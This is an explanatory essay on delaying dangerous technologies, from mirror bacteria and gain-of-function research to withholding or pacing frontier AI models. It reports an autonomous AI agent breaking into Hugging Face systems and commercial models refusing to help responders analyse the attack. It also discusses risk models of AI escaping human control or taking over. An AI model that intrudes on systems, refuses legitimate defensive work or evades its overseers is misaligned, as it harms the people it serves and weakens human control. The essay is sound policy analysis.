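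The research organisation RAND published the most detailed plan in July 2026. RAND's *Mirror Life* calls prevention the only reliable defence. Governments usually watch a technology develop and deal with harms as they appear, but with mirror life, defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because secrecy is unworkable and an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

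The plan relies partly on monitoring and verification, but RAND also says there are few reliable warning signs that somebody is close to success. Verification would therefore depend on tracking materials and laboratories' stated aims, and a government that hid both might escape notice.

A ban on creating mirror bacteria may have no violators to catch at present. The scientists who warned about these bacteria don't believe anyone is now trying to create them, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

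### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful to learn how it might become a pandemic threat. In 2011 two teams announced they had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Unlike mirror life, this research already exists, and its supporters defend it as a way to get countermeasures sooner.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until officials had rules for judging such work. It halted 21 projects, although the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten go ahead. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

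The value of the pause depends on how dangerous the work was. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working for a year on a dangerous, transmissible influenza virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu teams, replied that his laboratory's safeguards made the risk negligible.

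If the 11 projects that stayed frozen each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby described, stopping them for three years avoided a 0.3 to 3 percent chance of a pandemic. The pause only postponed some of that risk, because researchers could later do the same experiments. It reduced the total risk only if the new reviews blocked the worst projects or made them safer.

#### Whether the work speeds up vaccines

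Supporters argue that knowing which changes make a virus dangerous helps people recognise a threatening strain in nature and start on a vaccine earlier. Critics answer that laboratory results may not predict what happens in nature, and that trials and manufacturing take just as long either way.

The earlier COVID-19 model gives a rough estimate of 36,000 deaths prevented for each day sooner a vaccine arrives. A vaccine that arrived a month earlier would therefore save about 1.1 million lives in a similar pandemic. If such a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected benefit is about 21,500 lives saved a year.

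At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, ten laboratories would cause about 20,000 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than the number of lives the faster vaccine would save annually. The vaccine would also keep saving lives after the experiments ended. At the high end, one laboratory would cause as many expected deaths in one year as the faster vaccine would prevent in 65 years. This calculation assumes that the research speeds up the vaccine by a whole month, which nobody has demonstrated.

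A fair comparison must also include other ways to gain that month. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote for research funders, says that research with the potential for widespread harm should go ahead only if it meets four requirements:

- The researchers can show that they will work safely, securely and responsibly.
- They have taken steps to minimise the remaining risk.
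- They can give adequate assurances of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly.
- No safer research could achieve the same public health goals.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. NTI asks funders to consider whether spending the same money directly on vaccines or treatments would do as much good, even if scientists learned different things. An experiment that would speed up a vaccine could still fail this test, because faster manufacturing might save as much time without any new danger. NTI also wants researchers to have a plan for pausing and telling the funder if they unexpectedly discover something dangerous. Such a pause would be much narrower than a national freeze.

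#### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. He also ended American funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in countries without adequate oversight. New rules from the previous administration were due to take effect the next day, but Trump told officials to replace them within 120 days.

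The NIH then asked researchers to identify projects that might fall under the order, and in July it moved to suspend dozens of them, including some on tuberculosis. The government missed its September deadline for the replacement rules, so researchers had to stop work before they knew exactly what it meant to prohibit.

If officials miss their own deadline, a delay that is supposed to end when a condition is met can turn into a halt that nobody decided on. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so stopping useful research on it may also prolong exposure to an existing disease.

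### Buying time for broad defences

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the 38, proposed a way to connect delay with defence. He warned that if scientists identified a pandemic virus and published its genome, thousands of people would soon be able to make it. Someone who released it in several cities at once could spread it faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine, even one developed in 100 days.

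To gain time, Esvelt proposed agreeing internationally not to run experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, screening synthetic DNA orders, and making laboratories liable for disasters. For detection, he proposed searching the genetic material in sewage and other samples for any rapidly spreading sequence, known or unknown. The defences would include reliable protective equipment for essential workers and lights that kill germs in indoor air.

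Unlike a vaccine, these defences don't depend on which pathogen appears, so people can install them before an outbreak. The plan also gives the delay a natural end, when the equipment, lights and monitoring are in place.

If the hazard is 1 percent a year and the defences take 15 years to build, the chance of catastrophe before they are ready is 14 percent. A delay that halves the hazard cuts this to 7 percent, but if governments treat the delay as a reason to relax and take 30 years to build the defences, the chance returns to 14 percent. Esvelt's plan therefore depends on funding for its last part, building the defences. Masks and lights would do little against a threat that doesn't spread through the air.

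### When bans hold

Joy admired the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, while Freitas expected broad bans to fail. Sandberg found examples in the historical record that support both views.

| Technology | How well the ban worked | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blinding laser weapons | Well, with some evasion | Few armies wanted them |
| Human cloning | Well | Very little demand |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly | Materials and key parts are hard to get, and countries face political pressure |
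| Online gambling in the US | Partly | Banks had to refuse payments |
| Strong encryption | Badly | Anyone could copy the software |
| Recreational drugs | Badly | Strong demand and hidden production |

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places, when the incentives are strong, or when many groups are involved.

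The 1995 agreement on blinding lasers is the most encouraging example for anyone who wants to stop a weapon early. Countries adopted it before anyone had used such lasers in battle. According to the Red Cross, it was the first such ban on a weapon of military interest since governments banned exploding bullets in 1868. Some armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which partly get round the ban.

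In the 1990s, by contrast, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Export controls work on goods that have to cross a border, but an algorithm can be copied in seconds, and global trade over the internet was growing.

These examples are better evidence of why bans fail than that they work. If a ban succeeds because hardly anyone wanted the technology, the outcome might have been much the same without the ban. Few people wanted to clone a human, so the ban on human cloning provides little evidence about technologies that offer large profits or military advantages. Sandberg also notes that none of the bans was watertight.

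Researchers are easier to stop than criminals, because they usually work openly and need funding. This helps a ban take effect, but it also supports Freitas's fear that law-abiding people will obey a ban while criminals ignore it. Drug laws sharply reduced scientific research on recreational drugs while criminals kept inventing new ones. Funding restrictions can also fail when other funders step in. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders and several states paid for the work instead. The pauses on pathogen research could be bypassed in the same way.

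Mirror life meets Sandberg's conditions much better. It would be expensive and hardly anyone wants it, so a few large funders could block most attempts. It also helps that mirror life doesn't exist yet. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy a technology once it exists. But the cost may fall. If it halved every three years, a $500 million project would cost about $16 million after 15 years. Far more groups could then afford to try, and the ban would depend on few of them wanting to.

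#### Britain's explosives law

For his historical evidence against bans, Freitas used Reynolds's example of Britain's 1875 law and the German missiles that later hit London. The law did stop some responsible people. In 1936 it prevented the British Interplanetary Society, a group of spaceflight enthusiasts, from testing liquid-fuel rockets.

The example supports Freitas only if those tests would also have led to a defence. That is unlikely, because building a rocket is very different from shooting one down. Reynolds later made this point himself, writing that people got "war rockets before missile interceptors" (quoted in Peterson, *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*). A few more years of amateur rocketry would hardly have reversed that order.

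The British law didn't cause the German threat either. The V-2 missile came out of a 20-year German research programme, according to the RAF officer Bryan Hunt, and the German army paid for much of its development. The V-2 attacks lasted less than seven months and had no appreciable effect on the outcome of the war. The British government could still work on rockets, and did in the 1930s. The law was meant to prevent accidents with explosives, so it is a poor test of a deliberate ban on a weapon. It shows that one country's rules don't bind its enemies, and that a safety law can block research that lawmakers never considered.

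#### A better example for the critics

The treaty against biological weapons supports Reynolds's argument much better. Reynolds and Kopel (2000), in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, argue that both superpowers gave these weapons a low priority until they agreed to the ban in 1972. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme and built huge stocks of smallpox. If the Americans kept to the ban, a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage.

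The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the Soviet Union might have expanded its programme anyway. The treaty also had no inspectors, so its record isn't evidence of what a ban with enforcement would do. The ban on chemical weapons has an enforcement organisation, and Sandberg considers that ban fairly effective, although a few states have broken it. Reynolds and Kopel concede that the Soviet weapons were never used, which they credit to politics and culture. Sandberg thinks the taboo still helps to limit the spread of such weapons.

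Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, argued that a ban must be "both universal and perfect to be any good". Even if a ban stopped 99.999 percent of the research, a few secret projects in rogue states might do just as much harm, and the rest of the world would lack countermeasures.

Whether a ban is useful when some groups evade it depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose 50 groups would work on a technology, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe over ten years is 99 percent. If a ban stops all but one group, the probability falls to 10 percent. If that group responds as Reynolds and Kopel say the Soviet Union did, and its work becomes ten times as dangerous, the probability is 65 percent. The ban still helps, but it reduces the probability by only about a third despite stopping 49 of the 50 groups.

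Reynolds's point about countermeasures matters most when people need to develop a technology to defend against it. They don't need to with mirror life, because building mirror bacteria would not protect a country from somebody else's, and the defensive research that might help a little can continue under the ban.

Reynolds didn't object to every pause. In 1974 biologists themselves called for a narrow moratorium on certain genetic engineering experiments because they feared creating deadly bacteria or viruses. Researchers generally observed it until 1975, when they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. Reynolds called the system that followed a success and wanted a similar one for nanotechnology. But the early fears turned out to be exaggerated, and nobody had a strong reason to cheat during those few months, so Asilomar is weak evidence that a similar pause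 would hold against a determined rival.

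## Delaying AI systems while defences are built

AI companies delay their systems for two reasons. Sometimes a company holds back a finished model so that others can prepare for its misuse. At other times it slows work on its next model so that researchers can learn how to keep it under control.

When a company holds back a finished model, outsiders such as software maintainers and hospitals have to finish their defences before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. When it slows development instead, the defensive work falls mostly to safety researchers, who have to finish before a competitor builds the dangerous system.

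### Holding back a finished model

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. The capability usually appears first in expensive models at a few companies. Then costs fall, other developers catch up, and someone releases a comparable *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled afterwards. Toner argues that governments should use the buffer to make society more resilient, because they are unlikely to stop the spread.

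If defenders start work as soon as the capability appears, the exposure gap is the time they need to build the defence minus the buffer. A defence that takes 12 months leaves a gap of 7 months if the buffer is 5 months, and no gap if the buffer is 12 months.

In cybersecurity the buffer is short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. Attacks with open models can also be much cheaper. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

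A model that anyone can download may still be hard to run. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The buffer may therefore end sooner for a state agency than for a criminal working alone or a small hospital that wants to use the model for defence.

### Whether defenders finish first

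In a *defender-first release*, a company gives selected defenders early access and releases the model to the public later. This only gives them a head start if they put protection in place before an attacker obtains a substitute and before the public release. Commey calculated the chance of this as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which a rival obtains a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side succeeds before the window closes. The fraction in front is the chance that the defenders were the first to succeed.

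If defenders need a year on average, μ is 1. The table shows their chance of finishing first.

| Average time a rival needs | 3-month window | 1-year window | Unlimited window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years (λ = 0.5) | 21% | 52% | 67% |
| 5.5 months (λ ≈ 2.2) | 17% | 30% | 31% |
| 3 months (λ = 4) | 14% | 20% | 20% |

The middle row uses the midpoint of the current lag for open-weight models. Keeping the model private for longer than a year would add almost nothing, because a rival would probably have a substitute by then. Faster defenders would help much more. If they needed three months instead of a year, their chance of finishing in time with a one-year window would rise from 30 to 65 percent.

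The formula assumes that each side's chance of success stays the same from month to month, and that nothing speeds up or slows down both sides together. It also leaves out patches that don't work and defenders who leak the model. The lag is only a rough guide to λ, because it runs from the date a closed model is released, and a determined attacker might get a substitute another way, such as by theft.

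#### What happened with Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos to defenders first. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company held the model back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. From April, the partners in Project Glasswing used a preview version to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic's counts of reported and patched flaws in open-source projects give a rough value for μ. In late May, 1,499 reported flaws had no known patch. Maintainers patched another 532 flaws by early November, about five and a half months later. Even if all of these were already on the May list, maintainers fixed only 35 percent of it, which corresponds to a μ of about 1, or an average of a year per flaw.

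With λ at 2.2 and a four-month window, maintainers had about a 21 percent chance of patching a typical flaw before a rival had a substitute. But defenders only got access in April, and a two-month window lowers the chance to 13 percent.

This estimate is too low for well-staffed organisations such as Mozilla, but it may be too high for everyone else, because a patch protects nobody until users install it. Commey recommends basing the length of a window on milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on the calendar. For Mythos, that would probably have meant waiting much longer for the slowest projects, and rivals might have caught up by then.

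### When withholding delays the wrong people

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. A state agency could steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains open-source software probably can't do most of these things.

Withholding a model can hold back defenders more than attackers. In Commey's illustrative starting values, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so after a year 61 percent of the attackers have one but only 50 percent of the defenders do. Releasing the model at the start would have given the capability to the rest of both groups, which is a larger share of the defenders than of the attackers.

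Withholding a model can also hold back attackers more than defenders. If attackers obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, then after a year 82 percent of attackers still lack the capability, compared with 22 percent of defenders. Release would then help attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders. One of the best reasons to withhold a powerful model is that release would also help casual criminals, who have few other ways to get one.

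A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shows how restrictions on models can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent compromised some of the company's systems. The response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. Commey points out that the incident doesn't show that releasing more models openly would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model ready as a backup.

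Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31 percent, permanently controlled access in 18 percent and almost unrestricted open weights in 7 percent. But these figures mostly reflect the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32 percent of combinations. Controlled access was also best in 38 percent of the combinations with the most casual misuse, but in under 3 percent of those with the least.

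The user of the model has to specify how much weight to give irreversible harm. If an AI system could help somebody start a pandemic, that harm could outweigh everything else, and even a modest chance of stopping attackers might then justify withholding the system.

### Slowing development so that safety research can catch up

Withholding a finished model from release offers little protection if the danger is the model itself, because the company may still use it internally, and it might act against its developers' intentions there. Gan studies this danger and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

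The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI development. The example starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

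#### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that wants to slow AI might promise a *risk ceiling*, which limits the hazard in any month, and a *development deadline*, which limits how late each advance may arrive, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out the proposals that Gan analyses, with a ceiling of 1 percent a month for each company. The project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan sets the deadline at 12 months.

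Gan's ceiling on the hazard is 0.049 a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.8 a month just from being in use, or 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times to meet the ceiling.

If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months on Gan's central assumption, and the whole job would take at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development and 12 for delay, so the two promises appear compatible under that assumption. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the job takes more than 30 months even with all the computing power, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

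#### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a policy called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the same development path as it would have at full speed, exactly a year later.

The policy relies on the company's computing power growing during the wait. In the scenario, it doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Repeating the original development path then takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety research.

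This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's central assumption. At the central assumption, the chance is 2 percent.

The policy assumes that what researchers learn from early models still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as models advance, both promises can be kept only if safety research is more productive than it is under Gan's central assumption. The policy also requires the initial model to be fairly safe, because the company keeps using it throughout the first year.

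A monthly ceiling on the hazard still allows a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be 1.48 and the chance of catastrophe 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay is much less risky because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

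#### What customers lose

In the safest version of the policy, customers get no AI services for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of those services over five years, although the loss over the first two years is total. The five-year figure seems low because computing power keeps growing and models keep improving, so most of the value comes after development has finished.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, the company can still keep both promises with a smaller loss to customers. It learns for seven and a half months, then splits its computing power between customers and both kinds of research. Customers lose about 4 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, but the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

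Gan assumes that companies follow the rule. If only one company stopped serving customers, it would probably lose them to competitors, so even the cheaper version would need either a law covering every company or a government willing to pay.

#### The number that nobody has measured

All these results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan estimated this reduction from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that strict limits on risk could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If those limits have the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

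The 8 percent therefore follows from someone's opinion about the 40 percent, so it isn't evidence that a pause would work. Researchers can count the papers they publish or the faults they find in a model, but nobody has a way to calculate from either count how much the chance of catastrophe has fallen.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down makes matters worse because it adds state risk. In Gan's scenario, a rule that sharply limits computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A rule that makes companies use older models for research raises it by 17 points, because it mostly prolongs the last and most dangerous months.

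### Whether to pause early or late

A company that can afford only one long pause has to decide when to take it. Gan compares the benefit of another month with its cost:

- The benefit is the share of later hazard that a month's research removes, multiplied by the hazard still to come.
- The cost is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month.

At the start of the scenario, a month of waiting while ordinary research continues removes about 0.119 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.002. The advantage shrinks as models become more dangerous and less of the development remains. From about month 16, another month of waiting adds more hazard than it removes.

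This favours an early pause, but Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) gives a reason to pause later. According to Gan, Bostrom's model has several phases, and a later pause can be more valuable because researchers may learn more from a stronger AI system. For example, someone studying deception in AI may need a system that can deceive people well.

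Gan tested this with a 12-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, but all early knowledge remains useful, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the early knowledge is also lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9. Even then the timing makes little difference, since the late pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent and the early one to 30 percent. Waiting also carries a risk that these averages don't include, because a government that plans to pause in month 9 has to recognise when development has reached that point, and most of the danger comes in the last three months.

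Bostrom also counts *compute overhang* among the ways a pause can backfire, because chips that pile up during the pause could make later progress more sudden. In Gan's scenario, more sudden progress lowers the risk if the pause comes early, because the company spends less time at the dangerous levels. This assumes that advances are no more dangerous when they come close together. If they are more dangerous, the overhang could be harmful.

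Because Bostrom counts only people who already exist, the deaths that occur during a delay count against it. Gan leaves these deaths out. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If safe superintelligence would save everyone alive when it arrives, and a catastrophe would kill them all, a year's delay is worth it for existing people only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. On Gan's central assumption, the first year lowers it by 35 points, which easily justifies the wait. Each later year would lower it by less, and at some point more people would die during another year's delay than the delay would save.

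### What companies have promised and done

Companies' rules usually depend on what a model can do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reaches a defined level of capability triggers stricter tests, stronger safeguards and better security. Commey considers this a sensible trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models may warrant different decisions if rivals already have a substitute for one of them.

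Companies have sometimes stopped without such a trigger. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This delayed the release of a finished model, but the company could still work on the next one.

A promise to stop development is harder to keep, because competitors may carry on. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down that applied only if every rival did the same. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

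#### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI behave as intended.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He then proposed five principles for American law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

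- Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
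- The government can block training or deployment if a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. It would give people time to study each model before that model helped build the next. The last principle resembles the risk ceiling, except that an official would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate rather than measure a monthly hazard.

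Anthropic also took steps by itself. It postponed the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved to safety and related work, that more than 100 others were due to follow, and that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

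#### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project's median estimate, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is this small largely because the company's other research continues.

Waiting periods would delay AI more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait after each new model would delay it by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that a 14-day wait would delay AI that could do nearly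 all white-collar work by about four weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by three and a half to five months.

Gan's formula for a pause gives a rough estimate of how much such delays might reduce the risk. The table treats each delay as a single pause at the start of the 18 months, with ordinary safety research continuing. Both columns assume a 75 percent risk at full speed.

| Total delay | Chance of catastrophe, central assumption | If safety research is half as productive |
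| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 3 days (training delay) | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| 37 days (14-day waits) | 71% | 73% |
| 126 days (60-day waits) | 62% | 69% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% |

The figures for the waiting periods are probably too favourable, because the delays would be spread over the whole period and later months of delay are worth less. Even with these figures, the longer wait would provide only about a third of the smaller amount of time Amodei asked for in September.

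The training delay may be worth more than the three-day figure suggests. It is partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, and a rival who steals them doesn't need a year to catch up. Better security could therefore preserve the lead that makes longer delays possible. The engineers who moved to safety work could also increase the amount of research done each month, which the table holds constant.

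### The critics' objections

Some critics think these measures are far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The comparison assumes that there is a cliff nearby and that slowing down doesn't help the driver see it. If safety research is productive, slowing down does make the danger easier to see, but 14 days adds very little time for that research.

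The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether careful work at a moderate pace can be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Amodei asserts it can be but gives no argument. Mowshowitz accepts that good engineering prevents most problems with today's models, but this is weak evidence about systems far more capable than the people who check them. In Gan's terms, the objection is that safety research may become much less productive just when the danger is greatest.

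#### Whether one country can slow down enough

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. The group's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

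Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current AI. It would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, and it would depend heavily on verification because the two governments don't trust each other.

Amodei also wants coordination with China, but not a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies, The Indian Express reports. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a one-year pause gave the lead to a developer that did less safety research, the risk could rise from 75 percent instead of falling to 40 percent. Gan's model can't show how likely that is, because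 it treats the rival only as a fixed deadline. An agreement that held would remove the deadline, which is the main reason to settle for a pause of a few months.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded by proposing instead flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would restrict how intelligent AI becomes instead of how fast it develops, so it would keep AI below the most dangerous levels for as long as it lasted. The limit would need an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond the human level, and every developer would have to accept it.

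#### Who checks, and who decides

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the pause happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. An invented delay is less likely because the company's stock-market prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is also hard to check, because the company decides which research counts as safety work. Gan notes that authorities can detect large amounts of computing power but have more trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. Evaluators inside the company could check the dates and much of the work, which is a good reason to introduce them before relying on voluntary pauses.

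Others distrust the government more than the companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from competition. The argument about competition is weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models, since few newcomers can afford to build them, but it could become stronger as costs fall.

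Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to guard against arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risk against their own profits.
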